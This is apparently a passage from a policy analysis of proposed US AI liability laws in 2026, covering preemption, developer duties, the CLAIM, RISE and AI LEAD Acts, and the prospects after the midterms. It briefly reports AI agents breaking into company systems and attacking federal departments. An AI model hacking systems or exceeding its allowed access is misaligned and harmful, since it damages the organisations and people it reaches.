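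In June, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set national rules on transparency and audits and block certain state laws for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, or face penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those penalties would not compensate anyone, so the effect on victims depends on whether state tort claims survive.

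In 2025, the preemption clause in the 1978 airline deregulation law ended the CrowdStrike passengers' lawsuit over a faulty software update, although Congress had not written the clause with security software in mind. Any national AI law should therefore state that it does not preempt injury claims. Blackburn's draft comes close, with a clause preserving any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give victims stronger protection.

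By autumn the administration was arguing for liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Existing law can hold developers liable when a patient is physically injured, but a company that loses money when an AI agent breaks into its systems would have to rely on the same law that let software developers avoid paying.

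The agents' attacks on federal departments partly tested Musser's idea that a major cyberattack might change the administration's position on software liability. The administration asked AI executives to sign a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding", and in October its new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to report incidents and repair the harm. The administration did not ask Congress for a new right to sue.

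Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill still pending then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will also need new lead sponsors, since Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

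A narrow bill on hacking by AI agents probably has the best chance of passing. It has sponsors from both parties, recent victims of such hacking include some inside the government, and its duty of reasonable care is hard to call extreme. Trahan can expect more hearings on the CLAIM Act in a Democratic House, but strict liability will be difficult to get past the president. The RISE Act's broad immunity is unlikely to pass by itself. It could return as part of a compromise, because AI companies want a single national rule enough to accept some liability in exchange, and Trahan has already worked on both a national rule and liability.

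Insurers and manufacturers helped defeat UCITA, which suggests that business customers could decide whether AI liability bills pass. Hospitals, banks and retailers now buy AI under contracts that cap the damages they can recover. They would gain from a ban on unreasonable caps and from rules that direct injury claims to the developer, but lose from a rule that makes them liable in place of a bankrupt developer.
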